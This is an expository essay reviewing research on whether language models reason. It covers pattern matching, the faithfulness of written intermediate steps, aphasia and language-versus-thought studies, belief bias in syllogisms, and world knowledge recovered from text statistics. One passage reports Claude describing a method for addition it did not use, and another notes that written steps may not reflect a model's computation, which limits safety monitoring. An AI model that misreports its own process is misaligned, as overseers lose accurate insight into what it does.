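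The way the researchers presented the orbits explains much of this. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Nothing told it that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their own network continuous numbers instead, and added noise in training so that it would learn to cope with small errors. That network learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue the curve, as Kepler would have. When they let it see only the most recent positions, it represented Newton's forces. A standard approximation suggests why:

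next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that can see only the last two positions still needs the acceleration, and gravity determines that.

A network that learns by prediction can therefore learn Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues chose their restrictions knowing which law they wanted, so their result doesn't show that a network would discover an unknown law without such help. Both studies also used networks trained only on orbits, so they are weak evidence about a language model trained on physics textbooks. They show most clearly that two networks can predict equally well by different mechanisms.

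### Right answers for the wrong reasons

People and language models can also answer everyday questions correctly without a good model of the situation. *Wrong for the Right Reason?* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2025) found that language models sometimes answer correctly for the wrong reason, and sometimes fail badly by applying the wrong model of the situation, often as people do. A larger study, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories with a missing word. In one story the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets "warmer". People and models did well on this version. In another version the soup is on the table, so it should get colder, but both often answered "warmer". So their success on the first version doesn't show that they had worked out what the stove would heat.

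People were right 71% of the time. The types of question they found hard were also hard for Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers matched theirs best (a correlation of 0.89). Details that should not matter had large effects. When the story had coffee on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Some of these answers may not be real errors, since a reader could reasonably assume that Ali turns on the stove to heat the stew. A second group tended to repeat its mistakes when asked the same questions again, so carelessness doesn't explain them.

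Studdiford and Lupyan then examined Gemma's attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Some heads responded mainly to changes that alter the right answer, such as "north of" becoming "south of", and others mainly to changes that don't, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant changes made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to relevant changes had less effect than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

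The study gives direct evidence about Gemma's mechanism but only indirect evidence about people's, because similar answers can come from different mechanisms. Still, it undermines the common argument that models can't be reasoning because irrelevant details sway them, since the same argument would apply to people. Stronger models were more accurate (GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%) and less like people. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models also match patterns, using abstractions better suited to the task, but they could not look inside the models to check.

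Pattern matching can also achieve more than the phrase suggests. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in sentences with nonsense words. Language models could still often recover the meaning, for example by translating "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The models had to rely largely on the structure of the text because the nonsense words have no established meanings.

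### What written-out steps do

Many models write intermediate steps before they answer. These steps help because each run through a model's layers allows only a limited amount of computation, and the next run starts with only the text so far. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The whiteboard has to hold whatever the person needs next, but it doesn't have to explain the work. The person might do several sums mentally and write only the last result, or add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it. An observer who read the board literally would be wrong about the method, even though the answer depended on what was written there.

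Experiments confirm that steps can help without being correct. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe networks that learned to solve mazes by first writing out a search. Some learned from searches that belonged to other mazes, and they found correct paths about as often as networks trained on the right searches, or more often. Accuracy fell only when the training mixed correct and swapped searches. In another experiment, models that learned to answer questions from incorrect steps did better than models that learned from correct ones. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that nobody should call such steps "thoughts". They also found that people who saw a model's steps were more likely to accept its wrong answers. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) advises against relying on the steps to monitor models where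 safety is critical, until there is better evidence that the steps correspond to internal computation.

The maze experiments show that written steps can be useful without being true, but not that large models' steps are usually false or have no effect. When a task needs more computation than one run allows, the model has to record some intermediate results in the text, and in a long multiplication the simplest way is to write the actual digits. Researchers can test whether the model uses those digits by altering one and checking whether the answer changes. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models disregarded details of what they had written, and others in which the written steps left out factors that had influenced the answer. How faithful the steps are therefore depends on the model and the task.

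Kambhampati and colleagues go further and argue that when a model writes "aha", the word cannot express a sudden realization, because the model has no internal state that could have changed. Anthropic's study of rhyme suggests that models do have such states, since the model had settled on "rabbit" before anything in the text revealed it. In principle, then, "aha" could reflect a change in a model's internal state. But it may not, because models also learn from human writing that "aha" often appears at such points.

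### How well people report their reasons

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Presumably it learned to explain addition from textbooks and similar writing, and separately learned to add by whatever method lowered the training loss.

People also misreport how they reach their answers. In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people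 often explain their behavior by naming a plausible cause, without observing the real one. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this about people, and note that explanations given afterward mostly serve to teach or convince a listener.

A model's false account of its own method is therefore not good evidence that it doesn't reason, unless the shoppers' false accounts are also evidence that they don't. The comparison is limited, because a person who adds 36 and 59 on paper sees themselves carry the 1 and can truthfully say so. Claude described the school method after doing a sum without writing any steps. It is fairer to compare it with a person who knows at once that six times seven is 42 and, if asked, explains that it is six sevens added together.

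### Whether "reasoning" is the right word

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the word "reasoning" does not fit these models. Common definitions require thinking in a logical and systematic way. A language model only turns a limited stretch of text into next-token probabilities, and nothing in its training forces it to treat logically equivalent texts alike. Højer prefers the word "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample, and proposes to measure how far a model falls short of logical consistency:

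D(p(· | x), p(· | x′)) ≤ ε

Here x′ is a rewording of x that keeps its logic, and D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the same set of next tokens after x and after x′. If a model gives "mortal" a probability of 0.95 after one wording of a syllogism and 0.80 after another, ε is at least 0.15. A perfectly consistent reasoner would have an ε of zero.

The measure is useful, but the argument about the word has a weakness. Højer's description covers what goes into a model and what comes out. It would also fit a program that proves theorems by strict logic and prints them one symbol at a time, giving every token a probability of 0 or 1, so it can't rule out that a model reasons. Perfect consistency is also too strict a requirement, because people who answer differently about coffee and stew would fail it.

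*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* defends a similar view with an everyday example. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil. According to the article, it does so because written explanations of car trouble usually give these causes, much as a student can solve a familiar type of problem by recalling worked examples. That may well be right about the car. But the article also holds that the whole process runs on correlations in the data without reference to an external world model. The model doesn't inspect the car, but correlations in the data can produce an internal representation that the model then uses, as the Othello network used its representation of the board.

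Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. This leaves out consciousness and concern for the truth, but it is close to what people usually mean when they ask whether somebody reasoned or guessed. By this standard, Claude reasoned about Dallas, at least in part, because it went from the city to the state and from the state to its capital. It also reasoned about the sum, because the answer had to end in 5 and only one number in the range it had found does. A model or a person would not be reasoning if they answered that the stew on the table gets warmer because stew usually goes on a stove.

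## How much of human reasoning is done in language

Language models often work through hard problems by writing out the steps in words. Many people hear an inner voice when they think, so they may assume that they reason in words too. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) quotes an early statement of this view, from Socrates: "The soul when thinking appears to me to be just talking." If he was right, a system that has mastered language has mastered the medium in which people think, but otherwise its fluency may be a poor guide to its reasoning.

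Few people dispute that language carries thoughts from one person to another. It may also help people think, as a shopping list helps someone who could have remembered most of the items. A much stronger claim is that language is the medium of thinking, so that a person without words and grammar could not have the thought at all. Evidence that language helps people think does not establish this stronger claim. Nine objects may be easier to remember as "nine", but the digit 9 would work as well. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) point out in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that mathematics does not engage the brain's language areas.

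### Thinking without language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Fedorenko and colleagues review many cases in which people with aphasia had lost most of their vocabulary and grammar but could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what somebody else believed. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*). If words and grammar were the medium of thinking, these people should have lost the ability to reason as well.

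Two men who had lost most of their language in their forties could still do formal logic, which seems closer to language than chess does. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested the men, S.A. and G.S., in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. Both had great difficulty telling who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers showed them pairs of number lists, such as 5, 7 and 7, 5, 7, and they had to find the rule that turns the first list into the second (here, copying the last number to the front would work). S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, so they did about as well as people their age without brain damage. Both also scored far above the average for their age on a standard test of finding the missing piece in a pattern of shapes.

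Brain scans of healthy adults support the same conclusion. A set of connected areas, usually in the left hemisphere, becomes active when people understand or produce sentences in speech, writing or sign. Fedorenko and colleagues call this the language network. They report that it is largely inactive while people do mathematics, read computer code or think about what others believe, and that these tasks activate other areas.

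Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, most of whom did only some of the tasks. Finding the rules for number lists raised activity in the language network slightly, but the effect of reading sentences was more than four times as large. The participants also judged syllogisms, arguments meant to draw a conclusion from two premises. One premise was that if a block is large, it is not yellow. In the easy version, people learned that the block was large and judged whether it followed that it wasn't yellow. In the harder version, they learned that it was yellow and judged whether it followed that it wasn't large. The language network responded to both versions, since people had to read them, but only areas outside it responded more strongly to the harder one.

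This comparison detects only what the harder deduction adds. If people used language equally in both deductions, subtracting one response from the other would remove any sign of it. The results from the two men with aphasia don't settle whether pure deduction uses language, because the men could not do syllogisms in words, and the test with shapes requires guessing a rule as well as deducing what follows from it. The evidence that people can reason without language is therefore stronger for finding rules than for pure deduction.

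However, Baldo and colleagues found that people with aphasia or delayed language did worse on reasoning problems. Kean and colleagues respond that language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so one stroke can damage both. This is a good reply, because people who have lost both abilities may simply have two injuries, and even a few people who reason well without language show that reasoning doesn't require it. Language can still take part in reasoning without being necessary for it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) found that the language network responds when healthy people interpret events without words.

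S.A. and G.S. had also been speaking for more than forty years before they lost language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that a separation between language and thought in adults doesn't show that the two develop separately in children. Deaf children whose parents cannot sign provide more direct evidence, since some of them spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build causal chains, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Crows, elephants and octopuses also solve problems, apparently without language.

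The evidence on infants is less clear. If a toy is in one of two cups and the first is empty, it must be in the second. Kean and colleagues cite research suggesting that infants can make this kind of inference before they can talk, but also research in which children still failed simple versions of it at two and a half. So language may help children learn to reason logically even if adults can do so without it.

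Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. This claim is hard to reconcile with the aphasia cases for the kinds of thinking researchers have tested, but it could still be true of other kinds, such as working out a long legal argument. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that someone may yet find a task that requires the language network.

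Language models, like people, can think without words. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude reached "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas, without writing the word "Texas". A text-only model receives and produces words, but in between it computes with activations, which are no more made of words than the activity of neurons in a brain is.

### Formal and functional competence

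If language and reasoning are separate in people, a system might have one without the other. Mahowald and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It allows someone to write "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", matching "are" to "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which depends on abilities not specific to language, such as logic, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. To tell someone "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", a speaker needs to know grammar, but also to know the law and apply it.

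When people speak well, we normally infer that they can think. Mahowald and colleagues warn against making this inference about machines, and also against inferring that a program that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. They found that models since GPT-2 had largely mastered the forms of English, but that their functional competence was patchy and often depended on further training for that purpose. They concluded that predicting the next word is enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence.

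That conclusion was cautious, and for good reason. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that people express much of their knowledge and reasoning in text, so a model can learn some of it there. The separation in the brain also tells us little about how far this learning can go. It means that a stroke can remove one ability and spare the other, but not that a network trained on text must acquire only one of them. (These studies are not independent of each other, since Fedorenko is an author of all three and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum of two.)

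### Growing up and scaling up

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that human reasoning originates outside language. Intelligence, in his view, begins with the ability to model a changing world, infer its state and choose actions likely to achieve a goal, and brains have this ability from the start. A mouse, with no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours, can move through a new space and handle new objects. His view is compatible with predictive processing, but not with the idea that world models arise only from learning to predict.

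In this account, language comes later. It lets children learn from people they have never met, and lets adults recall and recombine what they know. Tenenbaum also calls it a medium of thought for long-term planning and problem solving, a stronger claim than Fedorenko and colleagues would accept.

He calls this way of becoming intelligent "growing up" and contrasts it with "scaling up", the approach of the large AI companies. They start with a simple mechanism for learning patterns and give it more and more data and computing power, hoping that world models and reasoning will emerge. He thinks this explains why the abilities of language models are so uneven. GPT-5.2, for example, got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest but missed more than a quarter of the questions in one for young children.

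Tenenbaum and his colleagues have built small systems that work the way he thinks people do. In one experiment, people read about a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks, some tall and near the center, others short and at the edge. They judged whether a bump to the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. The system used a language model only to translate the description into a program that simulates the blocks. It then ran the simulation several times, and the averaged results predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier system had predicted judgments about pictures of such tables.

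The experiment shows that a language model can usefully serve as a translator while something else does the reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how people reason, because a system can match their judgments without working as they do. Tenenbaum also acknowledges that researchers wrote at least part of the world model themselves in each area where such systems predict human reasoning well. He regards how a mind could build its own world model as a major open problem.

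His contrast is mainly about how systems learn, and systems that start differently can end up alike. The Othello network started without a model of the board and formed one during training, and training such networks on more varied games made them much less brittle. Built-in world models may well explain why animals learn so much from so little, but that doesn't mean a system that starts without one can't acquire it.

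### Why text might be a good medium for reasoning

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same technology. His *Language and Thought* (2024) starts from the observation that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language. A program trained on board games or faces may be excellent at its task, but it can't combine facts about objects, people and numbers in a single inference, as a chatbot routinely does.

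Rothschild's explanation is that language is extremely compressed. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes about 3. Most of the video records details that hardly matter, such as the exact shade of a wall in each frame, while the novel records who did what and why. Predicting what comes next is far easier when the description already leaves out most irrelevant possibilities. He concludes that language makes general reasoning computationally manageable, and that this supports a substantial role for language in human thought too.

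The aphasia cases don't refute Rothschild's argument, which concerns how much reasoning language can support. S.A. and G.S. show that some reasoning doesn't require language, but language can still be a good way to reason, just as written digits are a good way to add even though a merchant can add on an abacus. Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language is not sufficient for thought, because some people speak fluently but have difficulty reasoning. Those people show that grammar and vocabulary are not enough, but a language model has much more than grammar and vocabulary to draw on, because it has been trained on a large share of what humanity has written.

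This difference is also a problem for Rothschild. Text is compressed, but it also contains the results of people's past reasoning, such as proofs, diagnoses and explanations of why a plan failed. Video contains far less of this. Language models may succeed because of what people have written down, rather than because of language as a medium. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to train a system on equally rich information in a form other than language.

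In a note from May 2026, Rothschild says that reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, support his conclusions. These models do show that text can serve as working memory. But the maze-solving networks succeeded after writing out searches for other mazes, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from the extra computation, whatever the words mean. Rothschild takes language models as proof that learning a language from large amounts of text can make reasoning possible, but he leaves open how far language shaped human thought and how far human thought shaped language.

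### Reading and answering without concentrating

People often process language without much reasoning. After GPT-2 appeared, the blogger Sarah Constantin noticed that its samples looked normal when she only skimmed them. *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) describes the errors she found when she read them carefully. In one sample, some unicorns were named after their "distinctive horn" but had four horns in the next sentence. In another, the morning mist cleared "and the day turned to dusk". In a third, scientists reconstructed John F. Kennedy's brain with a sample from his chest. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong with such texts even when she asked them to look for flaws.

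Constantin suspects that unfocused people produce language in a similar way. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote, after 18 years of grading essays, that the median student mostly learns which words tend to go together. Such students usually get an exam question wrong when the usual word association and the underlying idea lead to different answers.

These are anecdotes, and several readers replied that they could easily tell from casual conversation how well someone reasons. Missing a contradiction while skimming shows that a reader didn't check, but it doesn't show how that reader would write. Still, the observation undermines the comparison critics often make between a model's quick answer and what a person can do with full attention, because much of what people say and read gets far less attention than that.

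A well-known puzzle shows the same thing under controlled conditions. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* describes tests of OpenAI's models on new versions of such puzzles. The oldest models gave no sensible answers, intermediate versions of GPT-3 often made the same mistake as people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually got the puzzles right. Asking the intermediate models to think step by step made them more accurate. However, the questions that were hardest for people were not always hardest for the models, so their similar mistakes may have had different causes.

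In 2019, Constantin thought that machine learning generally could not do effortful reasoning. That is no longer true, and the way reasoning models work through a problem before answering at least resembles concentrating.

### Logic and what people already believe

Even when people concentrate, they do not always reason from the words they are given. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed farmers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what color the bears there were. The farmers typically replied that they didn't know, that they had only seen black bears, or that Luria should ask someone who had been there. People from the same region with even a little schooling generally answered "white".

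Luria concluded that the farmers did not treat the premises as a basis for inference. But they were applying a sensible rule about evidence when they refused to say what they hadn't seen or to take a stranger's word for it. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) later found that adults in Brazil with little or no schooling reasoned more accurately when told to imagine that the premises described a distant planet. These adults were able to reason from premises, but people have to learn when to set aside what they know and reason only from the words. A language model is in almost the opposite position, since its training text is full of such puzzles and their expected answers.

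Schooling does not remove the influence of belief on reasoning. Take the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow, since mice also need water and are not flowers. The argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" has a false conclusion that does follow. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge only whether conclusions followed. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Participants were therefore right about 90% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and about 43% of the time when they conflicted.

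Earlier language models had the same weakness. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that Lampinen and colleagues found it in 2024, both in syllogisms and in a task of choosing which cards would test a rule. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) found that the models they studied had a logical procedure for syllogisms, which suppresses the term the two premises share and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. The procedure did not depend on the subject matter, but other attention heads interfered with it by mixing in knowledge about the world, which pulled the answer towards what was plausible. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a remedy that resembles Tenenbaum's proposal. It uses a language model only to translate the premises into logical formulas, and a theorem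 prover decides whether the conclusion follows.

The best newer models hardly need this on simple syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 100% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted. Three other models had gaps of less than two percentage points. One of these, GPT-OSS-20B, is fairly small, so size alone does not explain the result.

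Poddar and colleagues report much larger gaps for weaker models, up to 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but their measure exaggerates the effect of belief. Half of their syllogisms used invented words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and they counted the conclusions of those syllogisms as unbelievable. A program with no beliefs that always answered "incorrect" would be right in 78% of the cases where logic and belief supposedly agree and 26% of the cases where they supposedly conflict, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B answered "incorrect" about nine times in ten, so its gap could come mostly from that habit. The best models' near-perfect scores could not come from always giving the same answer.

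People also draw inferences from what they read that don't follow logically, often with good reason. If Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", most listeners assume that he won't get the money otherwise. In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so Mary's sentence leaves open what happens if Paul doesn't mow. But "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" does not suggest that there is no pizza if he isn't hungry. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on such sentences in four languages. People generally drew the expected inferences. Some models gave answers that fit the logical definition perfectly but not what a speaker would normally mean, and others applied a single interpretation to every sentence.

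Morosi and colleagues counted "no" as the right answer to whether Paul got his 50€ when the lawn had not been mowed. Answering that there was no way to tell was therefore wrong by their standard, though logically correct. A model that gives this answer differs from people in the opposite way from what critics usually expect, because it relies on what the words strictly imply, while people use what they know about the situation.

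## Knowledge of the world recovered from text

People use what they know about the world to go beyond the literal words of a sentence, and much of that knowledge also reached them in words. Nobody alive has seen ancient Rome and few people have seen a germ, so people know about such things by testimony, that is, from what others have said or written. This is the starting point of an argument that people and language models are in a similar position. Text contains traces of how the world is arranged, even where no sentence describes the arrangement, and a learner with enough text can rebuild much of it. If so, what people and models can know by testimony differs only in degree. The argument does not cover what people learn by looking, touching or trying things out.

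### What children learn from being told

The psychologist Paul Harris estimates that 99 percent of what children learn in school comes from testimony, according to Harvard Gazette's *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!* (2004). That figure is a guess, but his interviews with young children also suggest that they rely on testimony. Four- and five-year-olds told him that germs and oxygen exist, and readily admitted that they didn't know what germs look like. Harris and Melissa Koenig noted in a 2006 review that children of seven or eight accept that the Earth is a sphere and that thinking depends on the brain. Children can't observe either fact, and the Earth looks flat. However, Lane and Harris (2014) point out that even young children often reject claims that conflict with their own perceptions.

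Most adults likewise believe in electrons because of what they have read or heard, as NPR Illinois (2017) observes. *Others' words, not firsthand experience, shape scientific and religious belief formation* (2024) describes a theory by Shaocong Ma and colleagues that people are confident in their scientific and religious beliefs mainly because they trust their sources.

However, children rarely get testimony as text alone. A child who learns that the Earth is round has often held a globe, which a text-only model cannot do. Such models are therefore most comparable to adults reading about things they have never seen, even in pictures, such as the causes of an obscure war.

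### How word statistics carry facts

A text can convey a fact that none of its sentences states, because the fact affects which words people use together. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

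PMI(i, j) = ln [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

Suppose that 1% of passages contain "ski" and 4% contain "December". If the words were unrelated, 0.04% of passages would contain both. If 0.12% do, the PMI is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If "August" is as common as "December" but only 0.01% of passages contain both "ski" and "August", the PMI is −1.39. These numbers reflect when people ski, even if no passage states that skiing is a winter sport.

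Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what a program can learn from such numbers alone. In Wikipedia, how strongly two months go together depends mostly on the time between them. A word embedding program gives each word a list of numbers that reproduces these associations as closely as possible. Karkada and colleagues proved that, given this pattern, the program will place the months on a circle in calendar order. In the simplest version, month number m gets two coordinates:

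(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

The months form a circle, so December lies as close to January as to November, although 12 and 1 are far apart as numbers. By the same reasoning, historical years form an open curve, and American states form a rough map. Researchers found similar shapes inside large language models.

Text can contain evidence of facts that its writers did not know. In an example from AGI Friday, doctors record the symptoms of a new disease without understanding it, but a program predicts the next symptom in their notes better if it works out how the disease develops.

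### A map from five distances

A small example shows how much a learner can infer from partial information. Suppose scattered texts give five distances, in miles, between four towns: A to B is 3, B to C is 4, A to C is 5, A to D is 4, and C to D is 3. No text gives the distance from B to D.

Suppose A is at (0, 0) and C is five miles to the east, at (5, 0). B must be 3 miles from A and 4 miles from C, so it is at either (1.8, 2.4), north of the line from A to C, or (1.8, −2.4), south of it. D must be 4 miles from A and 3 miles from C, so it is at either (3.2, 2.4) or (3.2, −2.4). If B and D are both north of the line, they are 1.4 miles apart. If B is north and D is south, they are √(1.4² + 4.8²) = 5 miles apart.

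Suppose a letter mentions that D is the town farthest from B. The other texts had left only two possible distances between B and D, 1.4 miles and 5 miles. Since A is 3 miles from B and C is 4 miles away, D must be 5 miles away, so the letter settles the exact distance even though it contains no number.

Putting B north of the line was arbitrary. The mirror image of the map, with B in the south and D in the north, fits every text equally well, and so does the map rotated by any angle. More distances among the four towns would never show which map is right. The word statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied have the same limitation, because they depend only on how far apart things are.

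The known positions of some places can determine where another is. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) describes a method that builds a map from the distances between cities, or from how often their names occur together. It then shifts, turns and stretches this map until the cities with known coordinates are in the right places. In the example, the true positions of A, B and C would be enough to place D.

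*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested something similar with real cities. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on about 25,000 statements about five cities, including Paris, whose names were replaced with labels such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction from a hidden city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away, with some error added to the distances. When asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also often pick out the local food from among dishes of neighboring countries. GPT-3.5 already knew roughly where the known cities were, so it did not face the problem of the mirror image.

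GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its success was limited. The newer GPT-4 did better in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, instead of being trained on them, and was allowed no written steps. The main experiment still shows that training to predict separate statements can lead a model to a fact that follows only from many of them together.

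### Places, dates and colors inside models

The idea that text contains geographic information is older than large language models. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from how words occur together. Louwerse later reported with Nick Benesh that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is fictional, so a learner can recover a place's layout from words without any contact with the place, and recovering a layout doesn't show that the place exists.

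Color was another early test because it seems impossible to learn without sight. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of color words with a color chart on which the distance between two colors reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded to a significant degree. People compare and classify colors in writing, which is presumably enough to convey that orange is closer to red than to blue.

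The best-known study of places and dates is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of almost 40,000 places and more than 37,000 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and used probes to estimate coordinates and years of death from the activations. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the estimates explain, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. On names not used to train the probes, the largest model reached 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned coherent representations of the real world and not just a large collection of superficial statistics.

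Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested that contrast by repeating the analysis with superficial statistics alone. He replaced the model's activations with fixed word embeddings, averaged over the words in each name. These gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, while the smallest Llama-2 model reached about 0.88 and 0.78 respectively. The informative words were often ordinary ones. The names of places farther east had embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places farther west were closer to the names of American universities.

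Llama-2 did much better than the word embeddings, but mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Always guessing the average position of places in the correct country would score 0.96. Within a country, even Llama-2 ordered places poorly from north to south. Fixed embeddings of whole Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places with the same name, scored 0.79, but half of their estimates were off by more than about 2,450 kilometers, compared with about 760 kilometers for Llama-2.

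Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated that a probe might succeed just by learning where each country is, so they fitted probes without any places from a given country and tested them on that country. The probes usually put the country in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates. This fits the example of the four towns, because a model may represent how places lie relative to one another without representing latitude and longitude as such. But when Barenholtz left out whole continents, the estimates for all models and embeddings were worse than guessing the average.

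Barenholtz concludes that successful probes don't establish that language models have a model of the world, but he does not conclude that they lack one. His results support part of the testimony argument, since even very simple statistics carry about half the information on where places are. The results also weaken the claim that a model has built an accurate map out of these statistics. Defending that claim requires evidence about how models use what they represent.

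Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues found where a network represented the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed that location from Paris to Berlin. The network then also generated text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Other answers depended on the location, so it was not just part of a memorized sentence. Budding argues that models can have tacit knowledge, meaning an internal structure that works like a rule and causes the answers, though nobody wrote the rule down. This requires more than giving the right answers, but less than understanding the concepts of a tower and a city, which some philosophers consider necessary for knowledge.

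*How does a blind model see the Earth* tested models using only their answers. It asked a model whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes was land or water, and colored the point according to the probability of "land". The smallest model in the Qwen 2.5 series answered "land" everywhere. A model with 7 billion parameters produced smooth blobs in which the Americas were separate from Eurasia, and much larger models from several companies produced recognizable coastlines.

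Readers objected that the training text probably includes tables of coordinates. The author replied that a model that had memorized towns from such tables should show spikes of land around them, not smooth continents. This is a good reply for the small models, but large ones could have memorized far more. Even if a model did learn from tables, that is still learning from testimony. A pupil can learn Cairo's position from an atlas index in the same way, although the pupil can also look at the map.

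### Facts too obvious to write down

People seldom write down what everybody knows. A reporter covering a flood doesn't mention that water flows downhill, and few novelists explain that their characters have bodies. Critics can therefore argue that text leaves out the most basic knowledge.

Karkada and colleagues directly tested how much such gaps matter. They deleted from the Wikipedia statistics every case in which two months occurred together, which removed all direct information about how the months are related. The embeddings still placed the months on a circle in the right order. (The analysis left out May, which is also a common verb.) The order came from the seasonal words that occur with each month. "Ski" occurs more often in texts about winter and "beach" more often in texts about summer, so December and January have similar embeddings. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough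 to recover the order, but words without a season, such as "one" to "seventeen", were not.

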